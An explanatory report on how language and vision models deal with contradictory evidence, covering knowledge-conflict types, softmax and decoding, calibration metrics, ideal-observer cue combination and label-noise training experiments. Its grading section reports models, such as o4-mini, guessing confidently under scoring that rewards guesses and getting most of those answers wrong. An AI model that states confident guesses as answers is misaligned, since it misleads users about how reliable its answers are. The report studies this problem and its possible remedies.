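# How Machine-Learning Models Handle Contradictory Inputs, and How Their Confident Answers Compare with Human Judgement

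## Kinds of contradictory input, and ways to measure confidence

In machine learning, contradictory input is training data or a query that supports incompatible answers to the same question. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually gives a single answer to such input, often with no sign of the disagreement.

Suppose a user gives a photograph of a traffic signal to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and asks what colour the top lamp is. The top lamp is red in nearly all of the model's training data, amber according to a maintenance note that the user has pasted into the prompt, and green in the photograph. The model will normally give only one of these three answers. The example adapts a test item from *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), where the photograph also shows green but common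 knowledge and the false accompanying text both indicate red.

### Where the contradiction lies

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge conflicts in large language models (LLMs) into three categories, which later papers such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still use. In a context–memory conflict, the prompt supports one answer and the model's parametric memory supports another. Parametric memory is what training has stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The lamp example is a conflict of this kind, because the note lists the lamp as amber but the model learned that it is red. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the prompt contradict each other, whatever the model has learned. This would happen if the user pasted in a second note that lists the lamp as red. It happens often in systems that search the web and place several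 documents in the prompt at once.

The remaining category, intra-memory conflict, can arise when the prompt contains only a question, because the training data left incompatible answers in the weights. It is harder to observe, so researchers usually infer it when a model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes such answers mainly to conflicting information in the training data. Xu and colleagues also list random choice among possible words as the model writes its answer, and later edits to the weights that change a fact in one wording but not in another. Inconsistent answers therefore do not by themselves prove that the training data conflicted.

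All three categories come from work on text. Images add modality conflict, in which the picture and the text disagree. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) distinguishes disagreements about which object is present (a cat in the text, a dog in the picture), about an attribute (a red apple, a green apple) and about a relationship (a cat on the table, a cat on the floor). Parametric memory can interfere without anyone noticing, and *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) criticises earlier studies with images for not controlling for it. In the original traffic-signal item, for example, an answer of "red" fits the false text and common knowledge equally well, so an experimenter has to ask the question again without the text to tell the two influences apart.

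A single image can also contain a cue conflict, which experimenters create by making two of its features point to different answers. In the best-known example, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) filled the outline of a cat with elephant skin and asked both people and image-recognition networks to name the object.

Finally, the contradiction may be in the labels, because the people who annotate training and test data often label the same item differently. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses the term human label variation for plausible differences, not for errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. People agree on the capital of Italy, but they may differ on whether a comment is toxic or on what someone means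 by answering "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent".

This report does not cover contradictory instructions, such as when a system's operator and its user ask for opposite things, because they raise a question of authority rather than evidence.

### Conflicts with a fact behind them, and conflicts without one

Some of these conflicts have a correct resolution. If one document names last year's office-holder and another names this year's, a question about the current office-holder has one right answer, but the model still has to work out which source is right. Xu and colleagues point out that a document may contradict a model's parametric memory because the world has changed since training, in which case the document is right, or because someone has planted misinformation, in which case the memory is right. A fixed rule of always trusting either the prompt or memory will therefore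 fail in one of the two cases.

Other conflicts can't be settled by facts. Two newspapers may disagree about whether social media sites should verify their users' identities, one putting safety first and the other privacy. An image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin is neither animal, and Geirhos and colleagues told human participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, built this distinction into a dataset of 5,781 inter-context conflicts. For misinformation, outdated claims and faulty reasoning, they expect the model to find the one verifiable answer, and they score accuracy. For differences of perspective, ambiguous names and differences in level of detail, they expect a summary that covers every side. Medical cases appear in both groups. When two lines of reasoning end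 in different diagnoses and clinicians accepted only one, the model should pick that one. When one diagnosis is a broad syndrome and the other is a specific infection within it, both can be right. Strictly, a syndrome and an infection within it don't contradict each other, and neither do two documents about different people with the same name; they look contradictory only to a reader who takes them as rival answers.

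Accuracy cannot be used to score a balanced summary, so Yang and colleagues estimate how much each passage contributed to it. A small separate language model computes how probable the summary is given each subset of the passages, and a passage's contribution is the average rise in log probability when it is added to a subset. They then measure how unequal the contributions are, from 0 when they are perfectly even to 1 when one passage accounts for the whole summary. With two passages, the score is the difference between their shares, so a split of 80% to 20% gives 0.6. The score agreed with human judges of balance about as well as two judges agreed with each other, which was only moderately. A summary could also score well by drawing evenly on both passages and still obscure their disagreement.

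A model therefore handles a factual conflict poorly when it relies on the wrong source. When there is no fact to settle the conflict, it does poorly by hiding a real division of opinion behind one confident answer, even if it picks the more popular side. Statisticians make a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input itself and which further training cannot remove.

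The wording of a question can determine which kind of conflict it presents. The original traffic-signal item asks what colour is *usually* at the top of a standard signal. The true answer is red, but the benchmark counts green as correct. The prompt that includes the text tells the model to prioritise the image if the two conflict. Without that instruction, "red" would be a defensible answer.

### From scores to one answer

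A classifier, a model that assigns one label from a fixed list, computes a raw score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a label k with score z_k among K labels, the probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose the scores for green, red and amber are 2.2, 2.0 and 0.5. Their exponentials are about 9.03, 7.39 and 1.65, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 50%, 41% and 9%. The last step keeps only the most probable label, "green", so the output doesn't show that red had 41%. To measure how close two labels were, researchers often use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, where zero means no preference. Here the log-odds of green over red are 0.2, which equals the difference between their scores.

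A language model does the same calculation over its whole vocabulary of tokens (words or fragments of words) each time it writes one. Under greedy decoding it always outputs the most probable token, so it would answer "green" every time. If it samples at random according to the probabilities, it would answer "red" in about 41 runs out of 100. The model can therefore look certain or inconsistent with the same internal state, depending on the decoding setting, which has nothing to do with the evidence.

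Sometimes the disagreement is gone before this last step. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network shown the cat filled with elephant skin gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan. That leaves about 0.1% for the other 997 labels, including every breed of cat, so the probabilities would not have revealed the cat any more than the answer did.

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If the first token has a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.4. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities this way, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.63 for the same answer. Both methods measure the probability of a particular wording, so a model that might write "green" or "the green one" divides its probability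 between the two.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in words or numbers, such as "I am 95% sure". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as generated text, a number between 0 and 1 that the model produces after its reasoning and answer. This number need not match the token probabilities, so the model in the example could give "green" a probability of 50% and then write "95%". Ordinary users see only the 95%. Researchers have not settled whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts correctness. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that favour each, and finds that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

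### Calibration and confidence discrimination

Either kind of confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. The first is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and gets 80 of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is right on 70 of 100 answers given at 90% confidence and on 60 of 100 given at 60%, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.1.

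Confidence discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure, type-2 AUROC, comes from research on people, which *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews. "Type 2" refers to a judgement about one's own answer. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) defines the measure as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 90 and 60 and two wrong ones have 70 and 50, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

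A model can have one of these properties and completely lack the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the reverse, a hypothetical person who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every error. The table shows both cases, and a more useful third one, for 20 questions of which each model answers 14 correctly. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It depends on both properties, and lower is better.

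| Reported confidence | Expected calibration error | Type-2 AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100% on right answers, 99% on wrong ones | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 90% on ten answers (nine right), 50% on ten (five right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

Discrimination depends partly on how well the answerer does the task, which complicates comparisons between people and models. Someone who guesses on every question gets some right by luck but can't tell which. A model may therefore have a higher AUROC than a group of people only because it is better at the task. For tasks with two possible answers, psychologists correct for this by working out how much information about the task the confidence ratings reflect and dividing it by the amount the answers reflect. A ratio of 0.7 means that the confidence ratings reflect 30% less information than the answers do.

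Simple data-processing errors can also distort measures of confidence. Cacioli first reported that one of 33 models barely discriminated, with an AUROC of 0.53. However, 980 of that model's 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50, which the analysis software had filled in where it could not find a number. On the genuine responses, the AUROC was 0.80.

### Three human yardsticks

Measuring calibration or discrimination requires marking each answer right or wrong. When no fact determines the right answer, researchers use human judgement in three different ways.

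The simplest measure compares the model's top answer with the majority answer among people. It ignores how large a share each answer received. If 55 out of 100 people call a comment toxic and a model gives "toxic" a probability of 95%, the two agree perfectly by this measure.

The full human label distribution, meaning the share of judges who choose each answer, shows the difference. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the model's probabilities by halving the sum of the absolute differences, which for this comment gives 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also shows that ordinary calibration measures are misleading when people disagree. A classifier that reproduced the human shares exactly would always pick the majority answer, so its accuracy would be 100%, but its confidence on the toxic comment would be only 55%. The expected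 calibration error counts that gap as a fault, and the classifier could remove it only by giving probabilities that no longer match the human shares.

A distribution of human judgements is less reliable when fewer people contribute to it. Baan and colleagues used a dataset with 100 judgements per item, which gives a sampling error of about 5 percentage points on a 60–40 split. With five judgements, the error is about 22 points. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which collected five judgements per item for some of its labels, found that its results were stable when one vote at a time was removed. This supports the overall pattern more than the distribution for any single item. Distributions also include mistakes made through inattention, which can't be identified from the counts.

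The third measure is individual confidence, or how sure each person is of their own answer. It is easy to confuse with the distribution of answers. Suppose 100 people label two comments. On the first, 60 say "toxic" and 40 say "not toxic", and each is 95% sure. On the second, all 100 say "toxic", but each is only 60% sure. People disagree more about the first comment even though they are more confident in their answers. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of uncertainty in the item, and an annotator's low confidence as noise in the measurement. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates disagreement from individual uncertainty by asking each annotator for a range on a scale instead of a point, partly because people are poor at estimating their own uncertainty directly.

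For the first of those comments, a model that reports 60% for "toxic" matches the split in the population but is far less confident than anyone in it. Reporting 95% would match the confidence of a typical member of the majority but would not reflect the other 40 people.

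## Theory: what an ideal learner or observer does with contradictory evidence

### What training does with two answers

Training adjusts a language model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Imagine 100 documents that answer the same question in the same words, except that 60 give answer A and 40 give answer B. If the model gives A a probability of q and B the remainder, the average loss is

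L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this function is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. The loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. The loss rises without limit as q approaches 1, because the model gives almost no probability to the 40 documents that say B. The loss is therefore lowest under frequency matching, when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data.

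Individual training steps lead to the same result. Each document that says A pushes the log-odds of A over B up in proportion to 1 − q, and each document that says B pushes them down in proportion to q. The pushes balance when 60(1 − q) = 40q, which again gives q = 0.6. Training a model only to predict these documents therefore does not favor a probability of 95% for A.

Real documents differ in more than their answers, and a model's prediction depends on all the preceding text. Suppose encyclopedia-style pages say A 50 times and B 10 times, while forum posts say A 10 times and B 30 times. The totals are still 60 and 40, but the loss is now lowest when the model gives A 83% after encyclopedic text and 25% after forum text. A user's plain question may resemble neither, and the derivation doesn't determine how the model will respond to it. A model may also depart from the shares when one answer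 follows a rule the model can learn. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests for this with mathematical problems that each appear once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so that frequency matching predicts exactly 50%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument that doesn't require identical documents. If the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability make up a larger share of the training data than of the model's output, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss. At the minimum loss, therefore, the two shares are equal. This is a weak form of calibration, and even a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have it.

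Measurements of GPT-4 fit the argument. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts it according to how its answers score. Some overconfidence may therefore arise after the model has learned the shares.

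A model can also give contradictory answers when its training data contained no contradictions. When Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a calibrated model that hasn't learned a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates. Their 2025 paper proves that, for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the fraction of facts that appear only once in the training data, even if that data contains no errors.

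### Choosing the most common answer or choosing in proportion

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 still have to become one answer. Greedy decoding outputs A every time. Random sampling usually has a temperature setting, T, which divides the log-odds before the model draws an answer. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so at a temperature of 0.5 the model outputs A with probability

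0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%.

At a temperature of 1 the figure is 60%, at 0.25 it is 84%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

When a model must give one answer and the evidence is sound, greedy decoding is a better policy than sampling. Across many questions on which the documents split 60–40 and the majority is right 60% of the time, always choosing the majority answer scores 60%. Choosing answers in proportion to the split scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 scores 54%. On any single question with a fixed answer, however, greedy decoding is either always right or always wrong. If the majority answer is a popular misconception, a model that samples in proportion repeats it 60% of the time, while a greedy model repeats it every time.

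Psychologists have studied the same choice in people. They distinguish maximising, which means always picking the likelier option, from probability matching, which means picking each option in proportion to its probability. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* (2013) presents these as two policies for acting on the same probabilities. Two people or models can therefore assess the evidence identically and still respond differently.

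People often choose options in proportion to their probabilities, which lowers their scores. In *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* (2012), participants could have predicted 60% of stimuli correctly by always naming the most frequent one, but they roughly reproduced the frequencies and got 42% right. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024) models people's choices with an exponent on the probabilities, where an infinite exponent means maximising. The exponent has the same effect as 1/T, so human choices and sampled model outputs can be placed on one scale.

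But matching is far from universal. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) had people choose between two geometric shapes 480 times and paid them for each correct choice. One shape won on 70% of trials, so maximising would score 70% and matching 58%. In the last 60 trials, 13 of 39 people maximised, 11 matched and 8 fell in between, while most of the others chose roughly at random. When a third shape made the task more complex, 26 of 39 maximised and only 2 matched. In a similar task, Guinea baboons all ended up maximising, whether there were two shapes or three.

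Saldana and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people look for patterns in random sequences, but stop when a third option makes the search harder. This is not a full explanation, because earlier research found that people still match probabilities when they see only totals and have no sequence to search. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017) puts more weight on people trying out options and on the influence of recent outcomes. Under both explanations, a person who answers A six times in ten does not mean to report that the evidence is split 60–40.

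Choosing in proportion may also benefit a group. Saldana and colleagues describe an evolutionary proposal in which a population whose members always make the individually best choice dies out the first time that choice fails. They doubt that this explains behaviour in these experiments, partly because it doesn't explain why people match less when there are three options. Greedy decoding does carry a similar shared risk, since everyone who asks the same model the same question gets the same mistake.

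### Combining two measurements that disagree

In perception research, contradictory evidence usually takes the form of two noisy measurements. Suppose one instrument gives a length of 10 with a variance of 1, and another gives 14 with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so the first instrument is more reliable. If both measure the same length s, and their errors are independent and follow bell curves, the most probable value of s is the one that minimises

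(10 − s)² / 1 + (14 − s)² / 4.

Setting the slope to zero gives s = (10/1 + 14/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 10.8. Each measurement has a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance, here 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The variance of the combined estimate is 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8, lower than that of either instrument. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* (2015) derives the same formulas for people who use sight and the balance organs of the inner ear to judge how far they have moved.

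People give a cue less weight when it becomes noisier, as the theory predicts. In *Learning new perceptual skills* (2026), the experimenters added noise to binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. Participants immediately gave disparity less weight, whether the other cue was a familiar one (the object's size) or a newly learned sound.

The combined variance depends on the two variances but not on the two measurements. If the second instrument had also given 10, the combined variance would still be 0.8, and if it had given 30, the combined estimate would be 14 with the same variance. An observer who combines measurements this way therefore gains as much confidence from a contradictory measurement as from a confirming one. However, given the two variances, a gap of at least 4 between the measurements should occur about 7% of the time, while a gap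 of 20 is nine standard deviations and should practically never occur. A gap that large indicates that an assumption is wrong, most likely the assumption that both instruments measured the same thing.

### Inferring whether there is one source or two

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, model an observer who doesn't assume that two measurements have a common source. The observer compares how probable the measurements would be with a common source and with separate sources, and combines this with a prior probability of a common source. A large gap between the measurements makes a common source improbable, because the errors would have to be unusually large. The observer then averages the fused estimate and the separate estimates, weighted by the probability of each case.

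The table applies this model to the two instruments, assuming a 50% prior probability of a common source and lengths that vary around 12 with a standard deviation of 10. The first measurement is always 10.

| Second measurement | Simple fusion: estimate (variance) | Probability of a common source | Causal inference: estimates of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 (0.8) | 82% | 10.0 and 10.0 |
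| 14 | 10.8 (0.8) | 49% | 10.4 and 12.4 |
| 18 | 11.6 (0.8) | 1% | 10.0 and 17.7 |
| 30 | 14.0 (0.8) | below 0.1% | 10.0 and 29.3 |

Under causal inference, the second measurement pulls the first estimate a little when the gap is moderate and hardly at all when it is large. The observer's confidence also depends on the conflict. The variance of the first length is 0.99 given the first measurement alone. It falls to 0.83 if the second measurement is 10, but rises to 1.05 if the second is 14, because the observer is then unsure whether to combine them.

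Körding and colleagues tested the causal inference model on 19 people, who saw brief flashes and heard brief noises at five positions and reported where each one was. With four fitted parameters, the model explained 97% of the variance in the pooled responses. Simple fusion explained only 56% and greatly overestimated how far the flash would pull the reported position of the noise. A model that never combined the signals fitted individual responses much better than one that always did, but still worse than causal inference. The fitted prior probability of a common source was only 28%, so participants started out reluctant to combine the signals.

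Other perceptual studies describe a similar pattern. *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex* (2018) cites experiments in which perception returned to the more reliable depth cue as the conflict between cues grew. *Enhancement of visual cues to self-motion during a visual/vestibular conflict* (2023) calls the discrepant cue "vetoed" in such cases.

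The question of whether there is one source or two also arises with documents that seem to contradict each other but are about different years or people. The perceptual model would handle these conflicts well, but it does not account for a document that describes the same fact and is false. For planted misinformation, the observer would also need to estimate how likely each document is to be wrong.

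### Discrete answers and copied sources

Most questions people ask language models have discrete answers, and for these even simple fusion lowers confidence when sources disagree. If two sources are independent, their evidence adds in log-odds, so opposing evidence at least partly cancels. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) bases its account of conflicts between text and images on this rule. Suppose two possible answers, A and B, are equally likely at first, and one source alone would justify 90% confidence in A while the other alone would justify 80% confidence in B. The odds are 9 to 1 for A and 4 to 1 for B, which combine to 2.25 to 1 for A, so an ideal observer's confidence in A is 69%. A model that stays at 90% is not treating the two sources as independent evidence of those strengths.

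The rule also shows that the share of documents giving an answer differs from the probability that the answer is true. If the 60 documents that say A and the 40 that say B are each independently right 55% of the time, each multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Forty documents on each side cancel out, and the remaining 20 multiply the odds of A by (0.55/0.45)^20, or about 55. The probability that A is true is therefore 98%. But if all 60 documents copied one original and all 40 copied another equally reliable one, there are only two independent sources, and the probability is 50%.

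Frequency matching gives 60% in both cases. To do better, a model would need information about which documents are independent and how reliable they are. High confidence in A may therefore be justified when many independent sources favor A.

### Why grading can reward a guess

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" always scores 0, and so does "the sources disagree" if the answer key contains a single answer. A guess has some chance of scoring 1. Kalai and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that declining to answer is never the best policy under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

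A penalty for wrong answers can make declining better than guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and the test-taker has a probability p of being right, the expected score is p − (1 − p)L. With p = 20% and no penalty, a guess earns 0.2 points on average. With a penalty of 1 point, it earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it is better to decline and score 0. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t), which is 0.25 for a threshold of 20%.

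| Probability that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 0.25 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Decline to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row corresponds to a 60–40 conflict in which the majority answer has a 60% chance of being right. Even with a penalty of 1, the best strategy is to give that answer and leave out the other one. Abstaining scores better only when the penalty exceeds 1.5, and it still doesn't describe the conflict. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete. They also leave out questions whose meaning depends on context outside the prompt, such as one about "phones" from a user who means landlines. When no fact can settle a conflict, a penalty for errors alone doesn't reward reporting both sides,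 so a benchmark would need to give credit for that separately.

The argument matters only if benchmarks reward guessing and influence how developers build models. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. The paper also argues that scores affect developers' choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes many fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

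The 2026 paper also tested a simple remedy on four frontier models from 2025. Each model answered a question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two inconsistent. With ordinary grading, this reduced GPT-5's errors but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt announced scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1, the remedy raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Without the remedy, all four models declined to answer more often as the announced stakes rose, but they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

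### Four candidate causes and their predictions

A disagreement in the training data could disappear at several stages before the model answers, and each possible cause would have different observable effects.

One possible explanation is that the model doesn't retain which source made which statement. Cross-entropy loss favours learning a statement's source only where the source helps to predict the text. If the 100 documents don't identify their origins, the model can reach the lowest loss by learning only the share of documents that supports each claim, and it can't distinguish 60 independent reports from 60 copies. If so, naming the sources in the training data or in the prompt should make a model's answers follow the more reliable sources. The benefit should be greatest where reliability differs most, and absent where the sources are equally reliable.

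Another hypothesis is that training contains no penalty for inconsistency. The loss scores each prediction in its own context and never compares answers across documents. If "Who founded the company?" is mostly followed by A in the training text, while "The company's founder was" is mostly followed by B, the loss is lowest when the model gives A after the first wording and B after the second. This hypothesis predicts confident answers that change with the wording, whereas frequency matching without such context effects predicts a split of roughly 60–40 under both wordings. Adding a penalty for inconsistency should make the answers agree, though possibly on the wrong answer.

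If decoding discards the minority answer, the token probabilities should still contain both answers. For a 60–40 split, the log-odds would be about 0.4, and the minority answer would appear in about 40 of 100 samples at a temperature of 1, with no retraining. Decoding can't explain how the network tested by Geirhos and colleagues responded to an image of a cat with elephant-skin texture, because the network gave "cat" almost no probability even before decoding.

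Grading that rewards guessing should have its effect after pretraining. A model that has only learned to predict text should therefore be better calibrated than the finished version, and finished models trained with penalties for errors should decline to answer more often. The GPT-4 measurements are consistent with the first prediction, but reinforcement learning also changes much about a model besides its tendency to guess. Changing the penalty in the prompt, as in the SimpleQA experiment, shows only that existing models respond to instructions about scoring. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models under different grading systems.

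More than one of these causes may operate in the same model, and on a single question any of the four can lead it to give one answer without mentioning the other. Telling them apart requires experiments that change one cause while holding the rest fixed. Theory also can't establish how close a real network comes to the lowest possible loss, which documents influence its answer to a newly worded question, or how far later training moves its probabilities. In the example of the copied documents, even a perfect reasoner would need to know where the documents came from to choose between 98% and 50%.

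## Training experiments: models taught contradictory answers

Researchers can measure how a network learns from contradictory data by building the data themselves, so they know how often each answer appears. Experiments in the 2010s used images with wrong labels. Later experiments use mathematical solutions and invented biographies, and also measure the probability a model assigns to each answer.

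### Wrong labels on images

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. A standard image-recognition network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only about 10%, chance level, on new images. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again learned all of them, and their errors on new images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. Networks can therefore memorise false answers as completely as true ones. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) finds that networks that have memorised the same labels still differ substantially on images they haven't seen.

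Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on contradictory labels in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, showing each image once with its correct label and many more times with random ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still identified 91% of new digits. The researchers kept the number of correct labels fixed as they added wrong ones, whereas each image in the Zhang experiment had only one label, so every wrong label replaced a correct one. With more noise, the network needed more correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 when there were 10 random labels for each and 10,000 when there were 50.

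Counting the labels makes the 91% result less surprising. When 100 random labels are added to each correct one, about ten of them also name the right digit. The right digit therefore has about 11 of the 101 labels, while each wrong digit has about ten. A network that matched these frequencies would give the right digit a probability of 10.9% and each wrong digit 9.9%. Because the errors are spread over nine digits, it would still choose the right one every time, even though it gave that digit only slightly more probability than each of the others.

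*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for errors spread evenly over K categories. With enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. The limit is 90% for ten categories but 50% for two. The deciding factor is whether any single wrong answer is as common as the right one. When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the errors on particular digits, accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

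Language models also tolerate some scattered errors in their training data. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tunes existing models, training them further on worked solutions to reasoning problems. Some of these solutions contain invented formulas or false intermediate claims and end in wrong answers. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with flawed ones lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions increased, but even when every solution was flawed, it was only 9 points lower than with no flawed solutions. Because the models had already learned from other text, this experiment can't show how they would choose between two answers they had never seen.

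### Random errors and coherent errors

Krestnikov removes that prior knowledge by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors are random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x equals 2x + 15, but the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In the other, the errors are coherent, meaning that one false rule produces all the errors for a given type of problem. A rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets would give 2x + 5 for the same expression.

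The usual test in this field is pair accuracy, the share of problems on which the model finds the correct solution more probable than one particular wrong solution. It has the same weakness as accuracy on the noisy digits. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among the possible errors, of which there were 12 on average in this experiment, so each gets about 0.04. The correct solution is then twelve times as probable as any single error, and the model gets a perfect score even though it has no preference for correct solutions. Krestnikov calls this effect mass splitting.

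The remedy is to compare the correct solution with all the errors together. The aggregate share is

P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N)).

A model that splits its probability as above scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. A model that has memorised the one error in the training data and gives it the whole 0.5 also scores 50%. Frequency matching therefore always gives 50%, and a higher score shows a preference for the correct solution.

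| Model size (parameters) | Pair accuracy, random errors | Aggregate share, random errors | Aggregate share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, only the largest model preferred correct solutions, and its lead over frequency matching was 9 percentage points. Pair accuracy overstates this lead, putting it at 37 points. The smaller models' low shares for correct solutions don't mean that they preferred errors, because small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with only correct solutions, one with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million. On a second dataset,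 built differently, the largest model's share was almost the same (59.4%), but the preference for correct solutions appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

With coherent errors, no model preferred the correct solution. Mass splitting can't affect this result, because one rule produces one wrong solution per problem. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When the two solutions were the same length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

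Coherent and random errors also have different effects when they outnumber correct solutions. A small model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when coherent errors made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when they made up 80%. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one a probability of 20%. The model with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%, so it still favoured correct solutions relative to their frequency, although they no longer had most of the probability.

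The largest model's own answers, generated with greedy decoding, also differed: it solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. The gap does not measure preference alone, since the correct solution can be the most probable one simply because the various errors split the remaining probability among them.

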